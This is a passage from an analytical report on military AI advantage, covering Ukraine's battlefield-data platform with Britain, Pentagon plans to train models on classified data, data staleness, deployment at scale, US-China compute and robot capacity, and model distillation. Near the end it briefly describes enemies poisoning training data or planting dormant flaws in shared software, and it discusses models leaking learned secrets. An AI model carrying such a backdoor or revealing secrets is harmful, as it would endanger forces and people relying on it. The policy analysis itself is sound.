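Britain followed on August 24, when President Volodymyr Zelensky and the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, signed an agreement on Avengers AI Labs, a Ukrainian defence ministry platform where approved companies develop and test models. Much of its data comes from DELTA. The British government called this the first time Ukraine had opened its wartime data to an outside government, which is hard to reconcile with the German deal. Livingstone (2026), in *Ukraine’s deadly AI training platform for drone tech opens to UK companies*, makes the narrower claim that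 Ukraine had shared combat data with allies before but had not let a foreign country use the system on which it trains its own models.

In September the British defence ministry invited up to a dozen companies to propose projects. It particularly wanted technology that keeps working when communications are poor or satellite navigation is unavailable.

Ukrainian officials say Avengers AI Labs holds about 5 million labelled images and video frames of tanks, artillery, air defences, infantry and several kinds of drone. The ministry also claims that systems trained on the data analyse more than 100,000 drone video feeds a month and help identify about 70 percent of enemy targets in real time, as Antoniuk (2026) reports in *Ukraine to give Britain access to battlefield data to train AI*.

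At 25 frames a second, Ukraine's 5 million labelled frames would fill only about 56 hours of video, and the country has millions of hours of footage. Developers have no reason to label every frame, since neighbouring frames are nearly identical, and 5 million varied examples is still a large dataset. But the comparison shows how small the usable part of a military archive can be, even in a country that has worked hard on it.

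The 70 percent figure is harder to interpret. It could mean that the software detects 70 percent of the targets present, or that it contributes to 70 percent of the identifications soldiers make. In either case, the figure would not show how often the software mistakes a tractor for a tank. Judging what the data is worth would also require results from a similar system trained without it. The figure is better evidence that Ukrainian forces use the software widely than that it gives them an advantage over Russia.

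### How partners train without taking the data

British companies can train their models on Ukrainian images and test them on others, but they must work inside a secure perimeter on Ukraine's system and cannot download the dataset. *Ukraine is opening access to 5 million frames of real combat* (Mukhina, 2026) likewise reports that the data does not leave the protected system. Ukraine's defence ministry also removes identifying details and releases the data after a delay, to protect people who are still fighting.

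The secure perimeter protects the recordings much better than it protects the advantage gained from them, because Britain gains nothing unless the benefit of the data leaves. A trained model carries that benefit in its weights, so a company that takes home a better detector has something of lasting value even without any Ukrainian photographs. If Russia captured a drone with that detector on board, it might learn which disguises the detector misses.

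The first British product may test how far combat data transfers to other settings. Britain expects to use it at a defence site at home, to protect bases from protesters and people gathering intelligence, and perhaps later at airports, prisons and railways. The early pilot projects involve a maker of fibre-optic sensors, an AI specialist and a simulation company. If CSET's argument is right, the product will probably need plenty of local data too, because conditions at a British base differ greatly from those at the front in Donetsk.

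Fedorov has described the data as one of Ukraine's "cards" in negotiations with other countries. Ukraine can give Britain access without having any less data for itself, which isn't true of shells or missiles. Ukraine can also easily withdraw access, and new data keeps arriving, so a partner that wants up-to-date models has to stay on good terms with Kyiv.

In return, Ukraine wants better AI for its own war. Fedorov offered allies joint work on analysis, model training and new technology, according to The Straits Times' *Ukraine opens battlefield data access to allies’ AI models*. The article adds that Ukraine was trying to keep its allies' interest and funding in the fifth year of the full-scale invasion. But the data may lose value as a bargaining tool, because each new partner makes access less exclusive and an end to the fighting would stop the supply of new combat data.

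### Who should control battlefield data?

Economists call something a club good if many can share it at once but its owner can keep outsiders from using it, such as a subscription television channel. Kot and colleagues call battlefield data an "artificial" club good because outsiders stay out only if someone deliberately excludes them. They argue that defence ministries have a duty to manage the club by collecting the data, setting common standards and deciding who may use it.

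Companies often do this by default, because they make the drones, satellites and software that record the data. Kot and colleagues reviewed the published policies of NATO, several of its members, Australia and New Zealand. Every defence organisation recognised the value of battlefield data, but only Germany, Britain and the United States had policies for controlling some of it, and only the United States had a policy for using it to improve AI.

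Even under the American policy, the Pentagon often can't get data from systems it subscribes to or helped to build. Under US law, its rights to technical data typically depend on who paid for the development. The government has unlimited rights if it paid for everything, but private investment can restrict them a great deal. An army may therefore fly a drone for years without the right to train another company's model on its recordings. The British defence ministry has made a similar complaint about data its suppliers hold.

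Kot and colleagues also worry about dependence on foreign companies, which might share a country's battlefield data with their own governments or put commercial interests ahead of that country's security. The data may include fingerprints, faces and the movements of soldiers and civilians. Cheaper analysis gives armed forces a reason to collect more of it, whether or not they need it.

Companies reasonably object that they have less reason to invest in collecting data if governments can demand it and pass it to competitors. Kot and colleagues accept that any change must leave companies with good incentives. One approach they discuss is a federated catalogue, in which data stays with the organisations that hold it and approved users find and request it through a shared index.

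Avengers AI Labs resembles the club they proposed, because a ministry runs it and chooses which companies may enter. But their case for state control is mainly ethical and legal, and they do not test whether state control produces better AI. A state can also be a poor manager, as the Pentagon's paper backlog suggests.

### Should a model learn military secrets?

The United States has a different kind of exclusive data in its classified files, and in early 2026 the Pentagon was discussing how to let AI companies train models on them. The Decoder's *Pentagon plans to let AI companies train models on classified data* summarises the plan, which *MIT Technology Review* first reported, citing an unnamed US defence official. Training would take place in an accredited data centre, on a copy of a company's model. The Pentagon would still own the data, and company staff would see it only in rare cases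 and with security clearance. Officials intended to begin with unclassified material, such as commercial satellite images, to test how well the models performed.

Earlier contracts allowed companies to train older image-recognition models on classified data. The new plan would extend this to large general models such as those of OpenAI and xAI, which until then could process such data but not be trained on it.

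The usual way to let a model use documents without training on them is retrieval-augmented generation. *These startups are racing to make AI safe* (German, 2026) describes how it works for an intelligence analyst. Her agency puts the documents she is allowed to see into a secure library, indexed by meaning as well as by keyword. When she asks how many American warships are in the Persian Gulf, the system searches the library and passes the relevant reports to the model, which uses them to write an answer. The model's weights stay the same, and the system can erase the session afterward.

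Training a model on thousands of past assessments may teach it an agency's jargon and help it notice patterns across far more documents than it could read at once through retrieval. The advantage over retrieval is probably greatest for images and sensor signals. An analyst can look up a report about a submarine, but a model needs many examples to learn to recognise the submarine's sound among other noises. The size of the gain from training is still unclear, which is presumably why the Pentagon wanted to try unclassified data first.

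A model trained on secrets may reveal them. Intelligence agencies give each employee only the secrets their job requires. Brian Raymond, a former CIA analyst who now runs an AI infrastructure company, gives the example of an Iraq specialist who should never see the names of American informants in Asia. With retrieval, the agency can leave those names out of the specialist's library. If a shared model has learned them in training, it might reveal them in response to the right question. Emily Harding, another former CIA analyst, told German it was a Catch-22: "Feed it enough, it knows too much." But with too little data, the model can't do its job. The problem Raymond describes is real, though he has a commercial interest in this argument because his company sells tools for retrieval.

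An agency could restore the old boundaries by training a separate model for each group of secrets, but each model would learn from less data and miss connections between the groups. Finding those connections is one of the main reasons to train on classified files, so the safest arrangement would also lose much of the benefit.

Training also makes mistakes harder to undo. US intelligence rules treat collecting, retaining and sharing information as separate steps, and rest on the assumption that officials can label, trace and delete each item. Feldman (2026) argues in *The Collection Fallacy* that AI has made this assumption false. An agency that finds it should never have kept a file can delete it from a database. But the file's influence on a model is spread across a huge number of weights, and the surest way to remove that influence is to retrain the model without the file.

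Since the plan became public, the Pentagon has made more visible progress on using models than on training them. On May 1 it announced agreements with eight companies, including OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and SpaceX, to deploy AI on its classified networks for "lawful operational use" (DefenseScoop, 2026). No public announcement appears to confirm that any company has trained a large language model on classified data.

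The Pentagon has meanwhile been replacing Anthropic, one of its main suppliers. Anthropic wanted contract terms barring the use of its models for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous lethal weapons. The Pentagon refused and designated the company a supply chain risk, a decision Anthropic is challenging in court. Under secretary Emil Michael, quoted in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026), said that about 90 percent of the classified work had moved to other companies' models by September. He called it a mistake to have relied on a single model.

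This dispute is a reason to invest in the data before the model. An agency that had trained Claude on its classified data would have had to repeat the training on a replacement model. Well-labelled data would have made that much easier, because the agency could use it with any supplier's model.

Agencies may also do the training themselves. In December 2026 Salesforce launched a product that it says lets them train models, including open-weight models, inside classified networks with no outside connection (Help Net Security, *Salesforce lets agencies train AI models within their own security boundaries*, 2026). This would keep company staff away from the data, but it would not stop a model from revealing one user's secrets to another. A rival could also download the same open model, so any American advantage would have to come from the data and how well the agency used it.

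### How quickly does combat data go stale?

Combat data goes out of date as the enemy changes what it does, but some records last longer than others. Pictures of a tank stay useful for a long time because its shape remains roughly the same for decades, although its crew may weld a cage on top. A record of the radio frequencies that an enemy jams could be out of date within weeks. Pictures of Shahed-type drones have probably stayed useful for longer, including outside Ukraine, since Iran uses the same family of drones. In March Ukraine sent anti-drone specialists to four Middle Eastern countries facing these drones.

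A simple model shows why the rate matters. Suppose a military collects data at a steady rate and each batch loses half its value every h months, its half-life. After t months, the archive is worth as much as this many months of fresh data:

V = (h / ln 2) × (1 − 2^(−t/h))

The value of ln 2 is about 0.69. As t grows, the last term shrinks towards zero and the archive's value approaches a ceiling of about 1.44 × h. Near that ceiling, new data does little more than replace what has gone stale. The table compares two states that collect data at the same rate, one for four years and the other for one. The half-lives are assumptions chosen to show the range.

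| Half-life of the data | Value of four years' collection | Value of one year's collection | Newcomer's share of the leader's value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 4.3 months of fresh data | 4.1 months | 94% |
| 6 months | 8.6 months | 6.5 months | 75% |
| 24 months | 26.0 months | 10.1 months | 39% |

If the data ages quickly, old data is of little use and the advantage comes from continuing to collect it, so a state would lose most of its lead soon after the fighting stopped. An early start matters much more if the data ages slowly, and so does losing an archive to a spy.

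Ukraine's arrangements suggest that at least some of its data ages quickly. Fedorov advertised constant updates, and new combat records keep going into the Avengers collection. If the data lost half its value every six months, a three-month delay before partners saw it would remove about 29 percent of that value. This might matter little to a British company learning to recognise tanks, but a great deal to one trying to defeat the latest jamming.

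### What Russia and China can use instead

Ukraine's claim to have unique data does not establish a lead over Russia, which has fought on the same front for as long. Both armies use the Chinese-made DJI Mavic drone for reconnaissance. Russia presumably has footage that Ukraine mostly lacks, such as Ukrainian positions and Western-supplied weapons as an enemy sees them. Russia can also learn from its own attacks which drones get through. It is unclear how much of this material Russia has labelled or brought together in one place, and by CSET's standard that matters more than how much it has recorded.

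For NATO countries, Ukrainian data is most valuable for recognising and resisting Russian forces. It is much less certain to help in a war with China, because learning to find armoured vehicles in Ukrainian fields does little to help a model recognise warships in the Taiwan Strait.

China has no recent large war to learn from, but exercises can supply some of the missing data. Its forces can jam their own drones, hide their own vehicles and record how their sensors perform at sea or in bad weather. The physics of radio interference is the same in an exercise as in a war. China can also photograph American ships and aircraft in peacetime. But an exercise can't show how an enemy actually behaves under fire, including the tactics and radio settings it has kept secret for wartime.

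Simulation has a similar limit. It can produce millions of attempts to steer an interceptor into another drone at little cost. In 2020, CSET thought new methods might reduce the need for real-world data but was unsure whether they would suit military needs. They probably suit flying better than anticipating an opponent, because programmers know the laws of motion but have to guess at the enemy's plans. China might narrow the gap by asking Russia for combat records, though these would mostly show a land war against Ukraine.

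The United States has the same problem with China. Its recent operations in Iran and Venezuela gave it combat experience that China lacks, but against much weaker opponents. Neither country has data from a modern war with the other, so each would enter such a war with models trained on exercises, simulations and other countries' wars. The side that was faster to collect, label and learn from data from the first weeks of fighting might gain more than the side that started with more data.

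## How does deploying software at scale become an advantage?

A software improvement costs about the same to develop for 100,000 machines as for one, so a state with a large fleet can afford improvements that would not be worth their cost in a small one. The state benefits only if the update reaches the machines, works on them and changes how people use them.

### What a single update is worth

Suppose an update to a drone's guidance software raises its success rate from 50 to 60 percent (the numbers are invented). A force that launches 1,000 drones gets 100 more successes, and a force that launches 100,000 gets 10,000 more. If the update cost $1 million to develop, each extra success costs the smaller force $10,000 and the larger one $100.

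The alternative to better software is more drones. At the old success rate, the larger force would need another 20,000 drones to match the result, and the smaller one another 200. Many of the drones Ukraine builds cost less than $1,000, according to the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, Stanley (2026), in *Written Statement for the Record*. At $1,000 a drone, the update saves the larger force $20 million but saves the smaller one only $200,000, a fifth of what it cost. In general:

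net gain = N × Δp × v − C

N is the number of drones launched, Δp the rise in the success rate, v the value of one success and C the cost of developing the update. A success is worth $2,000 because each one took two drones at the old rate. The update breaks even at 5,000 drones. For a force of 100,000, even an update that raised the success rate by one percentage point would be worth developing.

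If both forces install the same update, the larger one still gets 100 times as many successes as the smaller one. Scale widens the gap only because the larger force can afford many small improvements that the smaller one can't.

A small force has few drones over which to spread the cost of improving software, but it can partly escape this problem by buying from a company that sells to many customers. *From Data to Victory* (Goldman and Grossman, 2026) describes how the American start-up Auterion partnered with a Ukrainian manufacturer, Vyriy Drone, to mass-produce drones that run Auterion's software. The software locks onto the pixels that show the target, so the drone can finish its attack after jamming cuts the link to its operator. Auterion can sell the same software to other drone makers, so customers in several countries can share the cost of an improvement.

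### How often to update

Suppose two forces start out equally good at some task, such as finding vehicles, and each update makes a force 5 percent better at it. One force updates every week and the other every four weeks. After 12 weeks, the first has made 12 updates and is 80 percent better than when it started (1.05^12 = 1.80), while the second has made three and is 16 percent better (1.05^3 = 1.16).

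This result assumes that the slower force makes fewer improvements. If its engineers worked just as fast but released their improvements every four weeks, both forces would be 80 percent better at the end of the twelfth week, and the force that updates more often would average only about 8 percent higher performance over the period. Frequent updates therefore matter most when there is a feedback loop, in which developers need what they learn from one release to make the next.

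Frequent updates also matter when the enemy is adapting. If countermeasures reduce each force's performance by 4 percent every week, the force that updates weekly still improves a little, while the other gets steadily worse.

| Change in performance after 12 weeks | Weekly updates | Updates every four weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Each update adds 5% | +80% | +16% |
| The slower force saves up its weekly improvements | +80% | +80% |
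| Each update adds 5%, but the enemy takes away 4% a week | +10% | −29% |

Gains of 5 percent can't continue forever, since a drone that already succeeds 60 percent of the time cannot become 80 percent more successful. Software also can't give a machine parts it lacks. Goldman and Grossman recount that Ukraine got round Russian jamming in 2024 with its pixel-locking software, and that Russia regained the advantage in 2025 with drones that trail a fibre-optic cable, which nobody can jam. These drones needed new hardware, which takes much longer to supply than a download. Where the hardware is already in place, an overnight update can change what a weapon does, which is one reason deployed software worries people who design arms limits.

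### What holds an update back

An army that can copy a new AI model for nothing may still lack the computing power to give it to everyone. If the model runs in a data centre and needs three times as much computing power per answer, the same chips can answer only a third as many requests. In June 2026 Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, said the Pentagon needed more capacity to take on more demanding uses. DefenseScoop's *1.5M people use GenAI.mil, Pentagon CTO says* (2026) reports a request to Congress for close to $30 billion in the 2027 fiscal year for AI supercomputers and the infrastructure to power them. Michael added that the Pentagon can't simply rent this capacity from commercial providers, because secret work needs separate data centres with no connection to outside systems.

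A drone or vehicle that carries its own chip doesn't have to wait for data-centre capacity, but it can run only a model small enough for that chip. The drone or vehicle also has to be compatible with the update. Suppose the 100,000 drones in the first example were split evenly among 50 types, and each type needed its own $1 million version of the software. With only 2,000 drones each, none of the types would reach the break-even point of 5,000, and the large fleet would have no more reason to pay for the update than a small one.

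Communications are another limit. A drone with pixel-locking software, for example, must have the latest version on board before it takes off. Stanley's office has been installing computing equipment with forward units in the Middle East. It also plans mobile data centres of up to one megawatt that can analyse drone video and signals on a truck or ship without an outside connection. Such equipment can keep working when the link fails, but its models will gradually fall behind those at home.

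Testing also takes time. Before software can run on a Pentagon network, it needs an "authorisation to operate", which certifies that its security risks are acceptable. ExecutiveGov reported Stanley as saying that getting one can take up to two years, by which time an AI model may be out of date. A force that waits two years for approval can't benefit from weekly updates. But it can't safely drop the tests, because an error in software that guides weapons may kill the wrong people.

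People then have to learn to use the new version. When Michael reported that GenAI.mil had 1.5 million users, 50,000 of them, about one in thirty, had signed up for training, and there was still a waiting list. Small defects waste time too. DefenseScoop reported that the platform could not produce spreadsheet files, so users who asked it to turn survey results into a spreadsheet had to copy out the text and build the file themselves.

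Spreading a software tool can take a lot of human work even when the tool is free to copy, as an example from the Army's 101st Airborne Division shows. Army Captain Ryan Hetrick's team worked alongside the division's soldiers to build an AI agent (a program that carries out a task in several steps) that cut one cyber job from 100 hours to 15. MeriTalk's *Army AI Tools Cut Cyber Workloads, Help Recruiters Navigate Policy* reports that his team then recruited the cyber officers who had been involved to promote the agent, and relies on trained enthusiasts to take such tools to other units. The agent saves 85 hours each time someone does that job, so its total value depends on how many other units do the same job in much the same way, which Hetrick did not say.

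The need for human checking can limit how far software scales even after people have adopted it. Army Cyber Command has been using AI agents to help defend and attack networks. Its commander, Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, said in October that humans still oversee all of that work, check it daily and retrain the agents where necessary (MeriTalk, *Army Cyber Command Expands Use of AI Agents on Its Networks*, 2026). If checking a task takes a tenth as long as it would take a person to do it, one person can supervise at most ten people's worth of output, however many copies of the agent the command runs. The command hopes to relax this limit by letting agents do more on their own as they prove reliable.

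Organisation can defeat a project that has overcome everything else. Goldman and Grossman list six common reasons why AI projects fail:

- The data is poor, scarce or unavailable when the model has to run.
- The computing infrastructure is missing or too small.
- The model isn't accurate enough.
- The model never leaves the laboratory.
- Nobody connects it properly to the systems people use.
- People and machine work badly together, or training is inadequate.

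If every project had a 90 percent chance of avoiding each of the six problems, independently of the others, only 53 percent of projects would avoid them all. Goldman and Grossman think armed forces are especially vulnerable because the units that build the infrastructure, develop the models and use them in operations tend to be separate and have little contact with each other.

### Good enough and in use

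Goldman, a cyber strategist at the US National Security Agency, and Grossman, a data scientist at the University of Chicago, call the goal "analytic superiority". They define it as the advantage a force gets when it can collect and process data, build models and put them into military systems, while preventing an adversary from doing the same. On this view, a force with working models in the field can have the advantage over one whose better models are still in the laboratory.

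Some of the best examples cited for this advantage involve very simple methods. In the Second World War the British used a rule of thumb called the "Tizzy angle" to steer fighters towards German bombers. It raised the interception rate to about 90 percent when they knew the bombers' altitude, and saved several minutes in setting a course. In Iraq in 2007, the National Security Agency began combining intercepted signals with satellite images and reports from raids, and processing the material inside the country. Information that had taken days or weeks to reach soldiers now took hours or even minutes. In both cases the gain came from getting a result to the right person in time. But both are successes chosen to illustrate an idea, not comparisons between forces that had better models and forces that used theirs more widely.

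Goldman and Grossman's argument is strongest for tasks that many units repeat, such as finding trucks in drone video. It is weaker where one exceptional result is enough, such as finding a single unknown flaw in a system that a whole country uses. A hundred thousand copies of a model that can't find the flaw may be less useful than one copy of a model that can. They reply that small specialised models found some of the same software flaws as Anthropic's Mythos, one of the most capable models of spring 2026. This is a good reason not to assume that only the best model will do, but finding a known flaw again is easier than discovering it.

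Jeffrey Ding makes a similar argument about whole economies in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024). He argues that spreading a technology through many industries has mattered more for the rise and fall of powers than leading in its invention. In the late nineteenth century, Germany led in chemistry, one of the most advanced sciences of the day, but Ding attributes America's rise largely to machine tools and interchangeable parts. American industry adopted these more widely because the country trained many ordinary mechanical engineers. In the late twentieth century, Japan excelled in consumer electronics and memory chips but did not overtake the United States, which used computers across more of its economy.

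Ding attributes the advantage mainly to skills. A general-purpose technology such as electricity is useful almost everywhere, but each industry has to adapt it, which takes many competent engineers as well as a few brilliant ones. Ding and Dafoe (2023) extended the argument to war in *Engines of Power*, using electricity as their main case. They expect AI to change many military functions over a long period, and to favour countries whose civilian industries already use it widely.

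Three industrial revolutions are a small sample, and AI may not follow the same timetable. A factory that adopted electric motors had to rearrange its machines, whereas office workers can start using a chatbot in a minute on a computer they already have. A country that invents AI able to speed up research might also gain a lot before anyone else adopts it. Ding's argument is still a reason to distrust any ranking of countries that counts only their best models.

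### The Pentagon's strategy and its results

The United States has made rapid deployment an explicit aim. On January 9, 2026, the Department of War (2026), the Trump administration's name for the Pentagon, ordered its staff to treat speed as decisive and to measure how quickly they adopt and update AI. Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth wrote that the risks of moving too slowly outweigh "the risks of imperfect alignment", meaning that a model may not do quite what its users intend.

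Several of the orders address the limits described above. The Pentagon must be able to deploy AI companies' latest models within 30 days of their public release, and officials must treat this as a main criterion when buying models. Every part of the department must list its data in a catalogue, and Stanley's office can order the release of data to cleared staff with a valid purpose. Anyone who refuses such a request must justify the refusal to an under secretary within seven days. A "Barrier Removal Board" that meets monthly can waive requirements that aren't written into law. The memorandum also calls for GenAI.mil to offer leading models at all classification levels, and for new systems to be modular, with parts that outside companies can replace. It calls for seven high-priority projects to give first demonstrations within six months.

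The clearest result is the growth of GenAI.mil, which opened in December 2025. Michael said only 80,000 people in the department had been using AI that month. Stanley reported 1.2 million users in May, Michael reported 1.5 million in June, and the department reported 1.7 million at the end of August. *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (Graham, 2026) reports a figure that a senior official gave in September.

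The weekly figure is the best evidence that people use the platform regularly. Michael's figure of 1.5 million probably included anyone who had ever tried the platform, since the later figure of 1.7 million did. He had described these people as using AI every day, and The Next Web's *The Pentagon’s AI platform went from 80,000 users to 1.5 million* repeated this as a count of daily users.

The record on the 30-day target is mixed. Nextgov's *Pentagon adds Google’s latest model to GenAI.mil as usage soars* (2026) reports that Pentagon staff got the full version of Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro in April, after several weeks with a preview, which seems reasonably close to the target. Adding a new supplier took much longer. OpenAI's *Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil* (2026) announced the plan on February 9, but the Pentagon did not add ChatGPT, along with xAI's Grok, until August 31, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez's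 *The Pentagon is giving 3 million military and civilian workers access to* (2026). The target concerns new versions of models, so this delay may not breach it, but for more than six months staff could not use one of the world's leading models on the platform.

By official figures, data access has improved. In October officials said that the department's data programme covered 800 sources and reached about 3 million users, according to MeriTalk's *DOD Officials Detail Push to Make Data Ready for Mission AI* (2026). They did not say what share of the Pentagon's data this represents, or how much of it is good enough to use. The Barrier Removal Board's effect is even harder to judge, because the Pentagon does not seem to have published a list of the requirements the board has waived. Stanley's warning about two-year authorisations came after the strategy took effect, which suggests that at least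 one important barrier remained.

Evidence about the quality of the work is thin. Michael cited an annual report to Congress that would have taken 200 hours of staff time but took five with AI. Hetrick's team built another agent for the White House's World Cup task force that cut a reporting job from about 20 minutes to 90 seconds. These are large savings, but officials chose the examples and did not say how many errors the new versions contained. A proper test would give the software to some units before others and compare the speed and accuracy of their work.

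Stanley told Congress that two software systems had enabled US forces to strike more than 13,000 targets in Operation Epic Fury, the American campaign against Iran in 2026. The systems were the Maven Smart System, which shows intelligence and targeting data on one screen, and a related data platform. He said that some targeting steps had shrunk from days to seconds, and that coordinating targets across the region took hours instead of weeks. Michael described a more limited role for AI, saying that people still drew up the target lists without it and that it helped them choose when to strike and with which forces. Faster planning very probably let the United States use its weapons at a higher rate. But the number of targets struck doesn't measure how many were the right ones, how many civilians died or how much the strikes achieved. Maven also began in 2017, so the January strategy explains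 little of these results.

By contrast, the strategy's drone project started very small. In January, troops in Florida sent four drones, some carrying explosives, against a column of inflatable tanks. The Potomac Officers Club, a networking group for defence contractors, reports that officials called this the first "kinetic drone swarm on U.S. soil" and planned another demonstration for June.

Goldman and Grossman criticise the strategy for focusing on computing power and the newest models. They say it has no method for deciding which uses of AI would help most in a war, and they expect many experiments to end without changing how forces fight. The criticism is mostly fair, although Hegseth ordered officials to measure each project's effect on its mission and to base later funding mainly on those measurements. The results published so far contain much more information about the use of AI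 than about its effects.

### American data centres and Chinese factories

The United States has a large lead in the computing power needed to run AI for many users. Of the AI computing power installed worldwide since 2022, 72 percent ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. The report draws on customs records and includes Chinese-made chips.

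Huawei's site at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, is one of the largest AI data centres in China. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* uses satellite images and other evidence to estimate that it had the computing power of 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips by August 2026. That is about 7 percent of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

China has plenty of electricity for such sites but not enough good chips. Nvidia's newest chips are about 2.5 times as energy-efficient as Chinese ones, according to an estimate quoted in Xataka's *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips*, so a Chinese data centre with the same power supply would do only 40 percent as much computing. Colossus 2's fourteenfold lead over Horinger comes from this efficiency and its much greater size. Epoch AI expects all the chips Huawei makes in 2026 to provide less than 4 percent as much computing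 power as Nvidia's. The worst shortage is of the fast memory that AI chips need. Epoch AI estimates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its entire domestic supply of this memory in 2028, its output would be only about 11 percent of Nvidia's.

The shortage may become more serious as AI agents take on longer tasks. Worldwide capacity to run these agents grew 4.6 times in a year, while overall computing power grew 2.6 times, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. The newest chips are especially good at running agents, so the country that can buy them probably gains more than its total computing power would show.

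Estimates of China's total AI computing power are uncertain. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* counted chips and arrived at the equivalent of 2.7 million H100s in April 2026. A second analyst at the same publication started from what China uses AI for and arrived at 2.8 million. The close match offers limited reassurance because the second estimate assumed that only 20 percent of China's chips are working at any moment. At 30 percent, it would have been about 1.9 million. The second analyst also estimated that the equivalent of 237,000 H100s running continuously could meet all of China's demand for inference, from chatbots to surveillance. If that is roughly right, a lack of chips was not yet the main reason ordinary Chinese firms used less AI, though it would become one if they all began to run agents.

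Chinese companies also rent computing power abroad. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimates this at the equivalent of about 1 million H100s in 2026 and expects it to reach 2.8 million by the end of 2027, according to ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака*. These chips help Chinese companies serve more users in peacetime. They would be much less useful in a war, because foreign governments could cut off access and an army would not want its secrets on them. The American total also overstates military capacity, because private companies own most of it and the Pentagon can't run secret work in their ordinary data centres.

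China's advantage is the number of machines it can build and equip with software. It accounts for over a quarter of the world's manufacturing, and the Chinese company DJI dominates the market for small commercial drones. *World Robotics 2025*, from the International Federation of Robotics, an industry association, reports that Chinese factories installed 295,000 industrial robots in 2024, more than the rest of the world combined. American factories installed about 34,000.

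| Measure | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Share of AI computing power installed since 2022 | 72% | About 10% |
| Computing power of a leading data centre, in H100s | Over 1 million (Colossus 2) | 81,000 (Horinger) |
| Industrial robots installed in 2024 | About 34,000 | 295,000 |

A robot or drone can run a small model on its own chip, so China's shortage of data-centre chips matters less for these machines, though training their models still requires such chips. Goldman and Grossman end with a related thought experiment. One side uses the best available models to advise commanders and plan supplies for a distant war. The other puts modest models into mobile phones and links nearby phones together, hoping to overwhelm its opponent in the first 24 hours. Goldman and Grossman do not say which side would win, but the second approach would suit a country that makes phones and drones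 in enormous numbers but can't get enough advanced chips.

The Chinese government's "AI Plus" programme, launched in August 2025, aims to spread AI through science, industry, consumer products, public services and government. The government wants more than 70 percent of the country to be using AI agents and smart devices by 2027, and more than 90 percent by 2030. Ding's argument suggests that China is right to prioritise wide use. But an adoption target, like GenAI.mil's user count, doesn't measure benefit, since a factory can install an AI system to satisfy officials and get little from it. A large number of robots can also be hard to update if they come from different manufacturers and run different software.

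America and China each have greater scale in a different kind of deployment. America can run far more copies of the most demanding models, which helps with programming, cyber operations, intelligence and planning. China is better placed to put simpler models into huge numbers of physical machines and to replace the machines it loses. Which advantage matters more would depend on the war, but in a long one fought with cheap drones, like the war in Ukraine, China's factories would probably matter more than America's data centres.

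### One fault in every copy

Machines that run identical software also share its faults. Suppose each of 100,000 drones independently has a 1 percent chance of failing on a given day. About 1,000 will fail, and the number will rarely exceed 1,100, so commanders can plan for the loss. Now suppose instead that all the drones share a fault, which has a 1 percent chance of disabling the whole fleet on a given day. The average loss is the same, but on most days no drones fail, and on about one day in a hundred they all do.

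In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate, and disrupted airlines, banks and hospitals around the world. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but many of the computers could no longer start properly and so could not download a correction. Technicians had to repair them by hand, one machine at a time, which took much longer than the update had taken to spread.

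On November 11, 2026, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways after several of them drove into a stretch closed for construction and one tried to get around highway patrol cars holding back traffic. Waymo then stopped driverless freeway rides nationwide, for the second time that year, according to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*. The company said there were no injuries or collisions. When a human driver makes such a mistake, the police stop only that driver, but Waymo's cars share a driving system, so the company had reason to fear that others would do the same, including cars that had never been near the site.

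The same article reports Waymo's finding that, over more than 270 million driverless miles, its cars were in 82 percent fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. A shared system can therefore be much safer on average but more likely to fail everywhere at once. A taxi company can suspend part of its service while engineers look for the cause of a failure, but an army under attack may have to choose between using software it no longer trusts and fighting without it.

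An enemy will also look for shared faults. Goldman and Grossman point out that it can attack every stage of the process, for example by poisoning the data a model learns from or hiding malicious code in the computers that run it. An intruder can also gain more when data is shared. Garrett Lee of the chip and software company Broadcom told an AI conference in November that a system with access to maintenance, supply and deployment records could work out which units were likely to be unready for action, even though no single document contained that assessment. Data centres can be attacked physically too. Stanley told Congress that Iranian drones and missiles targeted commercial data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain early in Operation Epic Fury. If a force depends on a few such centres, losing one can cut off many users whose own machines are undamaged.

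A force can limit the damage by running two different systems, so that one fault disables only half the fleet. But it then has to develop every improvement twice, and each version serves half as many machines, so the force loses part of the advantage of scale. It can also send an update to 1,000 machines first and wait to see what happens. This delays the update for the rest of the fleet, but it catches ordinary mistakes while they affect few machines. It won't catch a flaw that an enemy has planted and intends to trigger only when a war begins, and a force that updates every week gives its testers very little time to find one.

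## How quickly can a rival copy or work around the advantage?

A rival can usually match a better AI model within months, but it needs years to match the data centres and factories needed to use such models at scale. To match the model, it can train its own on the better model's answers, steal the model or the secrets behind it, download a model that its developer has published, or work out the methods independently. None of these provides the chips needed to run a model for millions of users, or the drones and robots that would carry it.

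### What distillation copies

In distillation, a developer trains its own model, the student, on answers collected from a stronger model, the teacher. Companies routinely do this with their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. Google, for example, distilled its Gemini Flash models from larger Gemini models.

Toner (2026), in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*, explains that distilling another company's model can speed up or replace some stages of training but cannot reproduce the whole model. The student model learns skills that appear in the teacher model's answers, such as planning a computer program or working through a proof. The student's developer doesn't get the teacher's weights, original training data or computing power, and still has to train a base model.

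Developers can reuse the answers they collect from a rival's model, which matters to companies short of chips. In 2024 researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model, turned them into 10,750 examples in two languages and trained an Alibaba model further on them. A former Alibaba engineer, cited in The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, said the approach was attractive because developers could reuse the answer to one expensive query.

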